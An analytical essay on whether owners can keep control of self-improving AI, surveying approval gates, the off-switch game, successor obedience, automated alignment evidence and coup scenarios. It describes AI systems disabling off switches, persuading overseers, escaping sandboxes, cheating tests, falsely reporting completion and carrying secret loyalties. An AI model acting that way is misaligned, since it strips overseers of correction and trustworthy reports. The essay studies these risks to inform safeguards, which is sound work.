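One obvious way to slow an AI agent is to require permission at certain steps. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates how much this slows a very intelligent agent. Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, assumes that intelligence helps an agent choose what to test next but does not make the test faster.

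In the model, an agent faces a pool of ideas, only some of which are any good, and tests them one at a time. Its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random. Suppose a clever agent has intelligence h, an ordinary one has intelligence l, and a fraction p of the ideas are good. The clever agent then finds good ideas faster by a factor of

(h + (1 − h)p) / (l + (1 − l)p).

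Luuk sets h at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and l at 0.1 for a "regular" one. If half of the ideas are good, the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast as the regular one, because guessing works quite well. If one idea in a hundred is good, it is 8.3 times as fast. However rare good ideas become, it is never more than nine times as fast (0.9 divided by 0.1).

Luuk then ran six scenarios, each 100 times. They differ in how much the agent knows at the start, how many useless ideas are in the pool, how long a test takes and whether some steps need approval. In the two scenarios with approvals, ten important steps take 20 times as long as a normal test in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one. The table shows how long the superintelligent agent took on average to make all the progress open to it, and how many times faster it was than a regular agent and than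 one that chose almost entirely at random.

| Scenario | Time taken | Speed against regular agent | Speed against near-random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no added useless ideas | 12.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless ideas | 13.1 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| Digital, no approvals | 10.5 | 8.6 | 77.2 |
| Digital, with approvals | 51.5 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| Physical, no approvals | 979 | 8.9 | 82.4 |
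| Physical, with approvals | 1,846 | 5.5 | 42.8 |

In the first two rows, the superintelligent agent's lead grows because the others waste time on bad ideas, while its own time hardly changes. Physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones, so the agent needs far longer with physical tests even though its lead is about the same. Luuk concludes that a large advantage in intelligence need not mean fast progress if real-world feedback is slow.

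Approvals slowed the superintelligent agent most. In the digital case, they made it take nearly five times as long. The regular agent took only 1.6 times as long, because it already spent most of its time on failed tests and the waiting added proportionately less. Each approval adds 19 units of time to a step, so the superintelligent agent's average delay of 41 units was equivalent to about two approvals. It still finished well ahead of the regular agent.

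This is encouraging for the owners, but the model assumes that its approvals are delays that "no amount of intelligence can bypass," which is the hardest part for the owners to achieve. In the model, the agent cannot forge a signature, persuade an official or find a path that nobody thought to guard. But in 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation obtained unauthorised internet access, as Chan and colleagues recount. Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence will find, controls of this kind are futile and only alignment is left. He replies that the agent would also have to find the flaw, get the means to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and that well-designed systems can make each of these hard.

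The simulation also assumes that every request for approval is eventually granted and that nobody has to judge whether a step is safe, so it shows only how waiting for approval affects the speed of self-improvement.

Two further assumptions affect the numbers. The limit of nine depends on placing the regular agent at 0.1, a value Luuk chose without measuring any person or machine. Had Luuk chosen 0.01, the limit would have been 90. Luuk also holds the time for each test fixed, although a superintelligence might invent better instruments or test several ideas at once. Luuk argues that new instruments need testing too, but concedes that later experiments could then become much faster. The protection is weakest in purely digital work, where tests are quick, and much of AI research is digital. Luuk recommends adding physical barriers there, such as keys held by several people, but expects commercial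 pressure against them.

### Measurements from 2026

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the figures Tadepalli uses, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. A doubling time of 131 days is a little over four months, close to the pace in the example of the monthly board meetings.

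Part of that growth came from buying more chips. Tadepalli, following work by Whitfill and colleagues, attributes 46% of it to better software. On a fixed stock of chips, the recent doubling time would therefore be about 285 days. Tadepalli's analysis uses 96 METR tasks that skilled professionals were timed completing, and such a set cannot measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. As models reach that length, the measurement becomes less informative, at the time when the owners would most want it.

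Companies have published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic produced the index by sorting its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it took, and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell which tasks changed or check the ratings.

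A rise from 1% to 26% in five months does not necessarily mean research became many times faster. If AI could do 26% of the work and people had to do the rest, Tadepalli's formula would limit research capacity to about 2.2 times what people could do alone, even with unlimited AI workers. This is a rough guide, because the formula leaves out the help AI gives people with the other 74%. The last part of automation matters most, because the formula's limit would rise to about 370 times if AI could do 90% of the work.

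Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains from AI of between 1.4 and two times, and staff at Anthropic reported a gain of about four times from its Claude Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these results, think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high. An earlier experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, so people can be wrong about how much it helps them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much computing the company was prepared to give AI workers, but not how much faster its research went.

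Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that software must become about 15% more efficient to gain one point on the index. They put the return to research at one, which means research effort must grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. Progress would therefore accelerate by itself if each extra point made research more than 15% more productive.

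Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If the models gave researchers no productivity gain at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The true figure may be lower, because the fourfold gain is probably too high and research depends on more than staff time. On this estimate, the self-improvement loop was not yet self-sustaining.

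But the 9% is an average, and the value of a point seems to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They lack public data on how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies and how much the companies spend on AI workers. The owners could measure both, so they are better placed than anyone outside to know whether their AI is close to the threshold.

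People trying to keep control of self-improving AI could not rely on a visible change of pace as a warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, much as an epidemiologist asks whether each infected person infects more than one other. It finds that improvements can begin to amplify one another before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without this amplification.

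In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the second doubling takes about 25 days less than the first. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed, because METR's estimate of 131 days has a margin of error from 107 to 161 days. A doubling time of two months would be hard to miss, but nearly ten months would have passed before such a doubling began, and the software would already be eight times as capable.

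## Formal models of a weaker principal and a stronger agent

Growth models can be used to estimate how much an AI might change between its owners' meetings, but not whether it would still follow their instructions. Economists have models of people who delegate to someone better informed, and computer scientists have worked out when a machine would let a person switch it off. All these models simplify heavily and are most useful for finding out which assumptions the owners' control depends on.

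### What an agent gains by knowing more

An agent may know things the principal doesn't, such as how hard a job is, which economists call hidden information. The agent may also do things the principal can't see, such as cutting corners, which they call hidden action. An "agency rent" is the agent's gain from either.

Suppose the ten owners want a design worth 150 to them. Half of such designs take 60 units of computing and half take 100, and only the AI knows which kind this one is. It asks for 100 and can use whatever is left over for its own purposes. If the owners agree, they always get the design and gain 50, and half the time the AI keeps 40 units as rent. If they offer only 60, the AI turns down the harder jobs, so they gain 90 half the time, or 45 on average. They therefore do better to grant the 100. The owners can still limit the rent because they can refuse the AI's request. If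 the design were worth only 130, for example, they would do better to offer 60, and the AI would get no rent.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) says that contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", and uses the economics of such contracts to study AI whose objectives leave things out. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same economics to "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own.

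The economist Robin Hanson finds this literature reassuring. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described people delegating more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer influence society's direction. Hanson expects the losses from delegation to grow roughly in proportion to its benefits. If AI does twice as much for its owners, they may lose twice as much to rents and failures, but they are still better off. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, in effect "infinitely smart" ones, and the rents are still modest. Hanson imagines a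 twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and thinks it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ones.

Hanson's own list should worry the owners somewhat, because they see very little of what their agents do, and thousands of copies of one model might coordinate easily. Even if he is right that intelligence alone does no harm, their AI could still be an unusually difficult agent.

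In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) looked for models closer to the owners' situation. After a long search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In most models, the principal knows every action open to the agent and can rely on a court to enforce their contract. Carlier and Davidson borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine finds a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The standard models assume that the principal would know about this option and therefore forbid it.

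The assumption about courts matters just as much. *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, a reply to Hanson, points out that human agents betray their principals when they can escape punishment, so his argument needs institutions or rivals that can restrain a powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson think contracts would hold while AIs were about as clever as people, or if other powerful AIs enforced them. A reader of their post objected that nobody needs a court to enforce an AI's motives, because its makers build them in. The objection is fair, but the makers then have to specify the motives correctly, which brings back the problem of the incomplete contract.

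Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. In that scenario, the danger comes later, when the AIs use what they have accumulated. If an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, economists don't count the shooting as an agency rent. The 40 spare units of computing are likewise a small loss to the owners, but what the AI does with them could matter a great deal.

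Hanson replied that one can always complain that an economic model's assumptions might be wrong, and that people who think AI is a special case should build a model that shows it. Carlier and Davidson doubt that we would learn much from such a model, because its conclusions would follow almost directly from its assumptions about what the principal had overlooked. Both sides have a point, but the existing models are of little help in understanding an agent that can do things its principal has never thought of.

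### The off switch

The owners would worry less about what they had overlooked if they could always turn the AI off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would let them. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no instinct for survival. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off.

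In the game, a robot is considering some action. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also tell a human its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is, because the human will allow a good action and stop a bad one.

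People make mistakes too. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the owners if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and that switching off is worth nothing. The AI gives the action a probability p of being good. The owners make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The AI then expects:

- 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1) from acting at once
- 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e) from waiting

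Waiting is better than acting if the owners' chance of being wrong, e, is less than the AI's, 1 − p. The AI defers only in that case. The table shows the result for owners who are wrong 5% of the time.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | The AI waits if owners' error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 10% |
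| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.49 | 0.1% |

As the AI learns more about what its owners want, their judgment must become more reliable for it to keep deferring to them. They are unlikely to become reliable enough, and they may well make more errors as the AI's actions become harder to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. An AI far better informed than its owners might think of them in much the same way, and it could do so out of concern for them.

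If the AI's confidence is justified, the owners even gain from losing the switch. At 99%, they get 9.8 on average instead of 9.4. But if the AI is 99% sure and such actions turn out well only 80% of the time, acting is worth 6 and waiting 7.5. The owners then need the switch, but by its own estimate the AI has no reason to leave it to them. The owners might find it very hard to tell from outside whether the AI's 99% is justified.

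The AI has more reason to wait when a mistake would do more harm. If a bad action does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, an AI that is 99% sure should wait for its owners' decision even if they are wrong almost half the time. If it is 99.99% sure, it should wait only if they are wrong less than about 1% of the time. So the owners might keep a veto over the most dangerous decisions for longer, if the AI recognises which ones are dangerous.

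Later work supports the link between uncertainty and deference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) confirms that a robot has less reason to allow shutdown if it is very sure what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows, for several models of human error, that a robot facing a fallible human will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

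Designers could try to make the AI less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the AI more willing to wait for the human's decision but less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A company in a hurry would be tempted to remove the extra doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the AI can learn about the human's wishes only from whether the human uses the off switch. If it had other ways to learn about them, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself.

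All of these results are about an AI that wants what is best for the human. A different AI might gain 10 from the action regardless of how it affects the owners. If the owners block one such action in five, waiting is worth 8 to this AI and acting immediately is worth 10, so uncertainty about their wishes doesn't affect its choice. It will wait only if disabling the switch might fail, and if failure would leave it with nothing, it needs at least an 80% chance of success before trying. To control such an AI, the owners would have to rely on locks, guards and monitoring, which a more capable successor would probably have a better chance of getting past.

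### A hundred successors

An obedient AI that designs its own successor also has to pass on its obedience. Suppose each generation does so with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that obedience never returns once lost. The chance that the system is still obedient is then 89% after 12 generations and 37% after 100. At one generation a month, 100 generations take a little over eight years.

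If the owners check each successor before it designs the next one, and catch and repair nine faults in ten, the risk at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and their chance of still having control after 100 generations rises to 90%. The table compares other assumptions, all starting from a 1% risk.

| What happens to faults | Chance that the 100th generation is obedient |
|---|---|
| Nobody catches any | 37% |
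| One check catches nine in ten | 90% |
| Two checks each catch nine in ten, and their misses are unrelated | 99% |
| Two checks each catch nine in ten, but miss the same ones | 90% |
| One check catches nine in ten for 50 generations, then none | 58% |
| Nobody catches any, but the risk halves with each generation | 98% |

As with the assistants that read for the owners, a second check adds nothing if it misses the same faults as the first. A check that works at first could also fail later, because its method may find faults only while people can still understand the system.

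An AI is more likely to stay obedient if faults are correlated across generations. Suppose the whole chain shares a single 1% risk, perhaps because the basic training method may be unsound. Either every generation is obedient or none is, so the chance of obedience after 100 generations is 99%, compared with 37% if each generation carries a separate 1% risk. But if the method is unsound, every copy of the AI has the fault, and the owners have no version without it to compare against or return to.

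In the last row, each AI is twice as good as its predecessor at passing on obedience, so the total risk stays near 2% however long the chain grows. People who want AI to take over alignment research mainly hope for this pattern. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree that the first step carries a 1% risk but expect very different results.

Nobody has measured the 1% figure, and the owners could learn less from a good record than they might think. Even if one generation in five lost its obedience, there would be about a 7% chance of twelve obedient generations in a row. The owners would also need to be able to tell when a generation was disobedient.

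### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI that wants to pass on its goals to a smarter successor can't predict exactly what that successor will do. Similarly, you can't predict every move of a better chess player, or you could play just as well yourself, but you can still expect the better player to win. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) named this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In it, an agent trusts a smarter agent because of how that agent makes decisions, without knowing what those decisions will be.

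Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, limits what an AI can prove about the safety of its successor. Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it would try to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So a consistent AI can't prove in general that its own methods of proof are trustworthy, and it can't approve a successor that uses those methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle.

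The AI could approve a successor that used a weaker system of proof, but each later successor would need a still weaker one, until the system couldn't be weakened any further. The obstacle matters less for today's AI models, which don't act on proofs, and people routinely trust colleagues and successors on ordinary evidence. But the owners can't assume that a perfectly logical AI could guarantee how its descendants would behave.

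The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks this kind of difficulty might protect people. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes over the world's resources to do it. In Gans's model, the strong can take everything from the weak, and the paperclip AI begins with no strength. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources too. The paperclip AI would therefore have the same problem controlling the specialist that people have controlling the paperclip AI. It can foresee this, so it never switches the specialist on.

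The paperclip AI is still willing to build research AIs, because Gans assumes that they gain no power directly and that the paperclip AI can withhold resources from them. But in practice, research may well produce weapons or ways to break into computers. The owners may also order an AI to build a successor that it would rather not build.

Gans says his result fails if an AI can improve itself and ensure that the new version keeps its goals, but he leaves open whether this is possible. If AIs can reliably pass on their goals, an obedient AI can have obedient successors, but a disobedient one has no reason to hold back from improving itself. If they can't, a disobedient AI has some reason to be cautious, but the owners should expect obedience to fade over successive versions.

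Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or more. Human institutions change as their members die and people with other ideas replace them. A digital system can store its goals in many copies and correct any that become corrupted. The institution could also keep the original AI and ask it to settle disputes about what the goals meant.

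This is consistent with the 37%, because copying an AI exactly adds no new fault, whereas designing a new one might. Owners who stopped at the twelfth generation and kept copying it would keep whatever obedience it had. Owners who kept improving their AI could compare each new design with an early version they trusted, although that version might not understand the later ones. Lock-in therefore works best for owners willing to stop improving their AI.

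They would also need an AI that started with the right goals, since exact copying would preserve any mistake in them. If the ten told their AI to protect the goals of 2026 against all interference, it might have to treat their own later attempts to change those goals as interference. In that case, the AI would be keeping its goals as instructed, but the ten would have lost the ability to change them, which is the second item on Aguirre's list.

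### What undecidability proves

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues claim in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no method of checking could ever be enough. They base their argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

No harm-checker can always determine whether a program will harm people, because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given any program T, we could build a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether T stops.

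The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that is right about every possible program. Many programs are easy to check. Yampolskiy, who argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that people can verify a noughts-and-crosses program completely. An imperfect checker can also be safe if it can answer "I don't know" and the owners run only what it approves. It would reject some harmless programs, and the owners would lose the benefits of those programs.

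Engineers already write some software, such as programs for train scheduling, in a restricted form that lets them prove things about it. The owners could likewise require each successor to come with a proof that it stays within certain limits. Finding such a proof might take a superintelligence, but a simple program can check it line by line.

Alfonseca and colleagues know about these restricted methods but think they are no use here. A superintelligence meant to deal with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, which is far more than today's proofs can cover. This is a serious practical objection, because nobody knows how to write "harms people" as a mathematical condition, and a proof about a program applies to the world only as far as its description of the world is accurate. But these are claims about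 what engineers can do, which the theorem doesn't establish. People use phones even though, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, the same theorem applies to their software.

Yampolskiy would answer that AI, unlike a phone, could end the human race. He thinks partial safety isn't enough when the stakes are that high, and he says nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved even in principle. He also quotes Yudkowsky's reply to the pessimists, which is that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every conceivable design, so one working design would refute it. The mathematics doesn't rule out a design that the owners can check, but it also doesn't establish whether such an AI could compete with one they can't check.

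### When AI supplies the evidence

Without a proof, the owners would have to judge each successor on evidence, and AI would probably produce most of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company puts N+1 to work, and it helps to assess N+2. They argue that even if the agents are not sabotaging anything, this process could produce a confident estimate that is badly wrong.

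The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge badly. Researchers cannot give an advanced AI a chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so they must use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much these reveal. Human scientists make mistakes of this kind too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Later experiments corrected them, but an alignment researcher may learn of a mistake only after the dangerous system is in use.

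Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find than a person's. Companies train AI partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI also makes mistakes that would not occur to a person. For instance, an AI testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to that model. Today's errors are often crude. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most of these errors now, but they may miss errors in harder work.

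Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose Agent N produces ten studies of its successor, and each would wrongly clear a scheming AI half the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a scheming successor passes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study clear a scheming AI, the successor passes all ten at least one time in ten.

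This makes the earlier calculation's figure of "nine faults in ten" look optimistic for later generations, since nobody would know how many faults the checks had missed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents on similar tasks that people can judge, in the hope that the skill carries over. They also suggest splitting a hard judgement into easier ones, although existing methods don't yet deal well with pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. A third suggestion is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Anthropic has tried automated alignment research on problems with objective benchmarks, partly to avoid relying on fallible human judgement.

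*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) disputes the assumption that more capable AI will produce alignment research fast enough to keep pace with the danger. Some forecasters rely on that assumption when they expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

### From intelligence to power

In the models so far, the more capable agent has mostly had goals that could set it against its owners. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether it would have such goals. A superhuman AI that always did whatever best served one fixed goal, as in the usual argument, would have reasons to control everything. But a system can work towards a result without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace imagines AIs that try to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would. They don't invent technology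 to manipulate everyone's brains, because their makers didn't train them to behave that way. Companies might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in surprising ways.

She also doubts that slightly wrong values must lead to disaster. People's values differ, and most of us don't consider it a catastrophe when someone else has influence. AI already learns what human faces look like well enough to draw convincing new ones, and it might learn values about as well. She makes one serious exception, for an AI that pretends to share its makers' values until it is free to act.

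If Grace is right, the owners' AI would have less reason to disable its switch. But her argument about values is more reassuring for humanity in general than for these ten people. An AI with roughly decent human values might refuse an order it thought cruel. Most people would be glad to live with such a system, but the owners would have lost some of their control to it.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) assumes that AI gains great power and asks whether people must then lose theirs. He distinguishes "power to" do things from "power over" others. A scientist who cures cancer, for example, gains power to do many things, and so do the patients. According to the standard argument, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, but this is power to do things, so it doesn't follow that people lose theirs.

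An AI might still want power over people to use their labour or stop them interfering. Bales notes that this requires abilities within a certain range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI couldn't dominate people, and a very strong one would have little to gain from their work or fear from them. Even within that range, trade might serve it better than force, since people could fight back with the help of other AIs. The risk is much greater if its goals cover vast areas and long periods, because it might then want resources that people need to live. Bales considers the arguments for this speculative and the question unsettled.

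Most of his doubts are about whether people would suffer or lose their say in the world. They give the owners less reason to expect to keep control. An AI above the Goldilocks zone might leave the ten alone, trade with them generously and take most of its resources from elsewhere in the galaxy. The ten would then be safe and rich but unable to stop the AI.

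## Game theory and scenarios of rival controllers

In the models so far, the ten owners are one group with one AI. In practice, the owners may disagree, and other groups may be building similar systems. A group that would gladly stop may carry on because it expects a rival to continue. The number of groups therefore affects how well anyone controls AI, and there are good arguments for and against having fewer.

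### The case for fewer groups

A pause works only if everyone who could break it keeps to it. Suppose each developer of self-improving AI has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreed pause, independently of the others. With two developers, the pause has an 81% chance of holding. With ten, the chance falls to 35%, and with fifty the pause is almost certain to fail.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that humanity could lose control if a single person released a capable AI without safeguards. If each group with such an AI independently has a 1% chance of releasing it that way, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten groups and 63% with a hundred.

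A group without close rivals could also develop AI more slowly. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar mainly warn about concentrated power, but they accept that a single central project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and make it harder for anyone, including the AI itself, to steal a copy of the model. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* likewise lists the possibility that concentration would reduce other risks from AI among the top arguments against working to prevent it.

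A bolder argument is that one ruler, or a very small group, with an obedient superintelligence would be safer than many rivals with one each. On this view, rulers are ruthless largely because they fear being overthrown. A ruler whom nobody could threaten could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could ask his AI for the truth whenever he wanted it. Whether or not this is right about rulers, it assumes that the AI obeys and answers honestly, which is what the ten need to find out. Only the simpler point, that fewer projects have fewer chances to build a disobedient AI, holds without that assumption.

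### What a small group misses

Having fewer projects also means fewer people who might notice a mistake. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI. With five projects whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 23%. Five projects would be as safe as one only if they criticised one another well enough to cut each project's risk to about 1%.

But the projects may all use the same training method, and the 5% may be the chance that this method is unsound. Five projects then carry no more risk than one, and they have five chances to discover the problem. So whether more projects are safer depends partly on whether their failures would be independent.

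Rivals could also check a project better than it can check itself. A project that audits itself has to rely partly on its own AI, which may have the fault the auditors are looking for. Forethought points out that several projects of similar strength could use their AIs to monitor one another, whereas nobody may be able to check a project that is far ahead. A second check helps only if it catches faults the first one misses, and the ten may find that the best source of such a check is a company they are trying to beat. That company would need to see their secrets, so neither side has much reason to arrange it.

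Secrecy is likely to increase as AI takes over research. Today many employees need access to their company's best models to do their work. Forethought expects this need to disappear, perhaps leaving only senior leaders with access. It also noted in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. Outsiders cannot correct mistakes in a system if they don't know what it can do.

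The owners may also lose honest criticism from the AI. Many powerful people prefer advisers who agree with them, and these ten can train theirs not to contradict them. If they do, it may not warn them when they are about to approve a bad successor.

A small group is also easier for an AI to persuade, though the group's rules can make this harder. Suppose the AI tries to persuade its owners to give it more freedom, and has a 30% chance of succeeding with each one, independently of the others.

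| Who must agree to give the AI more freedom | Chance that the AI gets it |
|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 97% |
| At least six of the ten | 5% |
| All ten | less than 0.001% |

The safest arrangement is to require all ten owners to approve each new freedom for the AI but let any one of them shut it down. If a shutdown needed all ten to agree, the AI would have to persuade only one of them to keep it running. However, letting any one owner stop the AI means that one nervous owner could halt the whole company, so a group in a race would be tempted to drop that shutdown rule. The percentages also assume that the owners decide independently. If all ten read the same report from the same AI, persuading one of them may be nearly the same as persuading them all.

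### The people who could refuse

Forethought studies coups in which a few people use AI to seize a country. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. AI could remove this dependence by letting a leader replace these people with AIs that are openly loyal to him alone, or have AIs built that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to him. He might also keep the most capable AIs to himself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

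In one of the report's invented examples, Dr Nathan Reeves heads a central AI project for the US government in 2030. Once he has an AI that can improve itself, he gradually replaces his human researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, and no outside organisation can detect it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

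Reeves is in a weaker position than he seems. An AI proposed the plan, other AIs carried it out, and he has only AIs to tell him whether it worked. If the new systems were loyal to the adviser instead of Reeves, they would behave the same way until the two wanted different things. Forethought recognises that if people have failed to align their AI without realising it, a coup might succeed only "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves."

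The staff whom Reeves replaced could have refused to help him, and they might also have noticed that the AI was no longer obeying him. An engineer who checks a successor for secret loyalties would also be checking for hidden goals of the AI's own, since these would look much like a hidden loyalty to Reeves. This last point is an inference. Forethought says that replacing human developers could leave little human oversight and make it easy to alter systems without detection. It is describing an executive who alters them, but an AI would have the same opportunity.

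How much the owners lose by replacing their staff depends on how well the staff still understand the AI's work. If the work has already become too fast or too strange for the staff to follow, the owners lose little. But while the staff can still follow it, they are the owners' best independent source of information about it. An owner who replaces them early because he fears they will disobey him loses that information when it is most useful.

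Some of Forethought's remedies would reduce the owners' authority. It wants research AIs to refuse to insert secret loyalties, whoever gives the order. An owner might dislike an AI that can refuse his orders, but one that refuses to hide things from auditors would also be easier for him to audit. Forethought also recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off switch that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as its makers expect. This would not reduce an honest owner's authority.

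### Whether to start

When the ten decide whether to begin recursive self-improvement, a rival group may be making the same decision. People at the FAR.AI event in October 2026 disagreed about whether this situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. Conitzer worked out a simple version of the situation to see when it is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

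In his game, a player who starts self-improvement gains 1. Each self-improvement process also does expected damage d, which both players suffer equally. If the damages add up, two processes do expected damage of 2d. The table shows what the ten receive.

| What happens | The ten receive | d = 1/4 | d = 3/4 | d = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2d | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Only the ten start | 1 − d | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
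| Only the rival starts | −d | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting changes the ten's result by 1 − d, whatever the rival does. If d is 1/4, both players start, and both end up better off than if neither had. If d is 3/4, starting still improves each player's own result, but they end up with −1/2 each when they could have had 0 if neither had started, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If d is 3/2, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start, even if the other already has.

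The rivals therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma only if their belief about the risk falls in a fairly narrow range, with d between 1/2 and 1. They don't face one if they think the danger is small or very large. Within the range, they would need a way to hold each other to an agreement, because each gains by breaking it.

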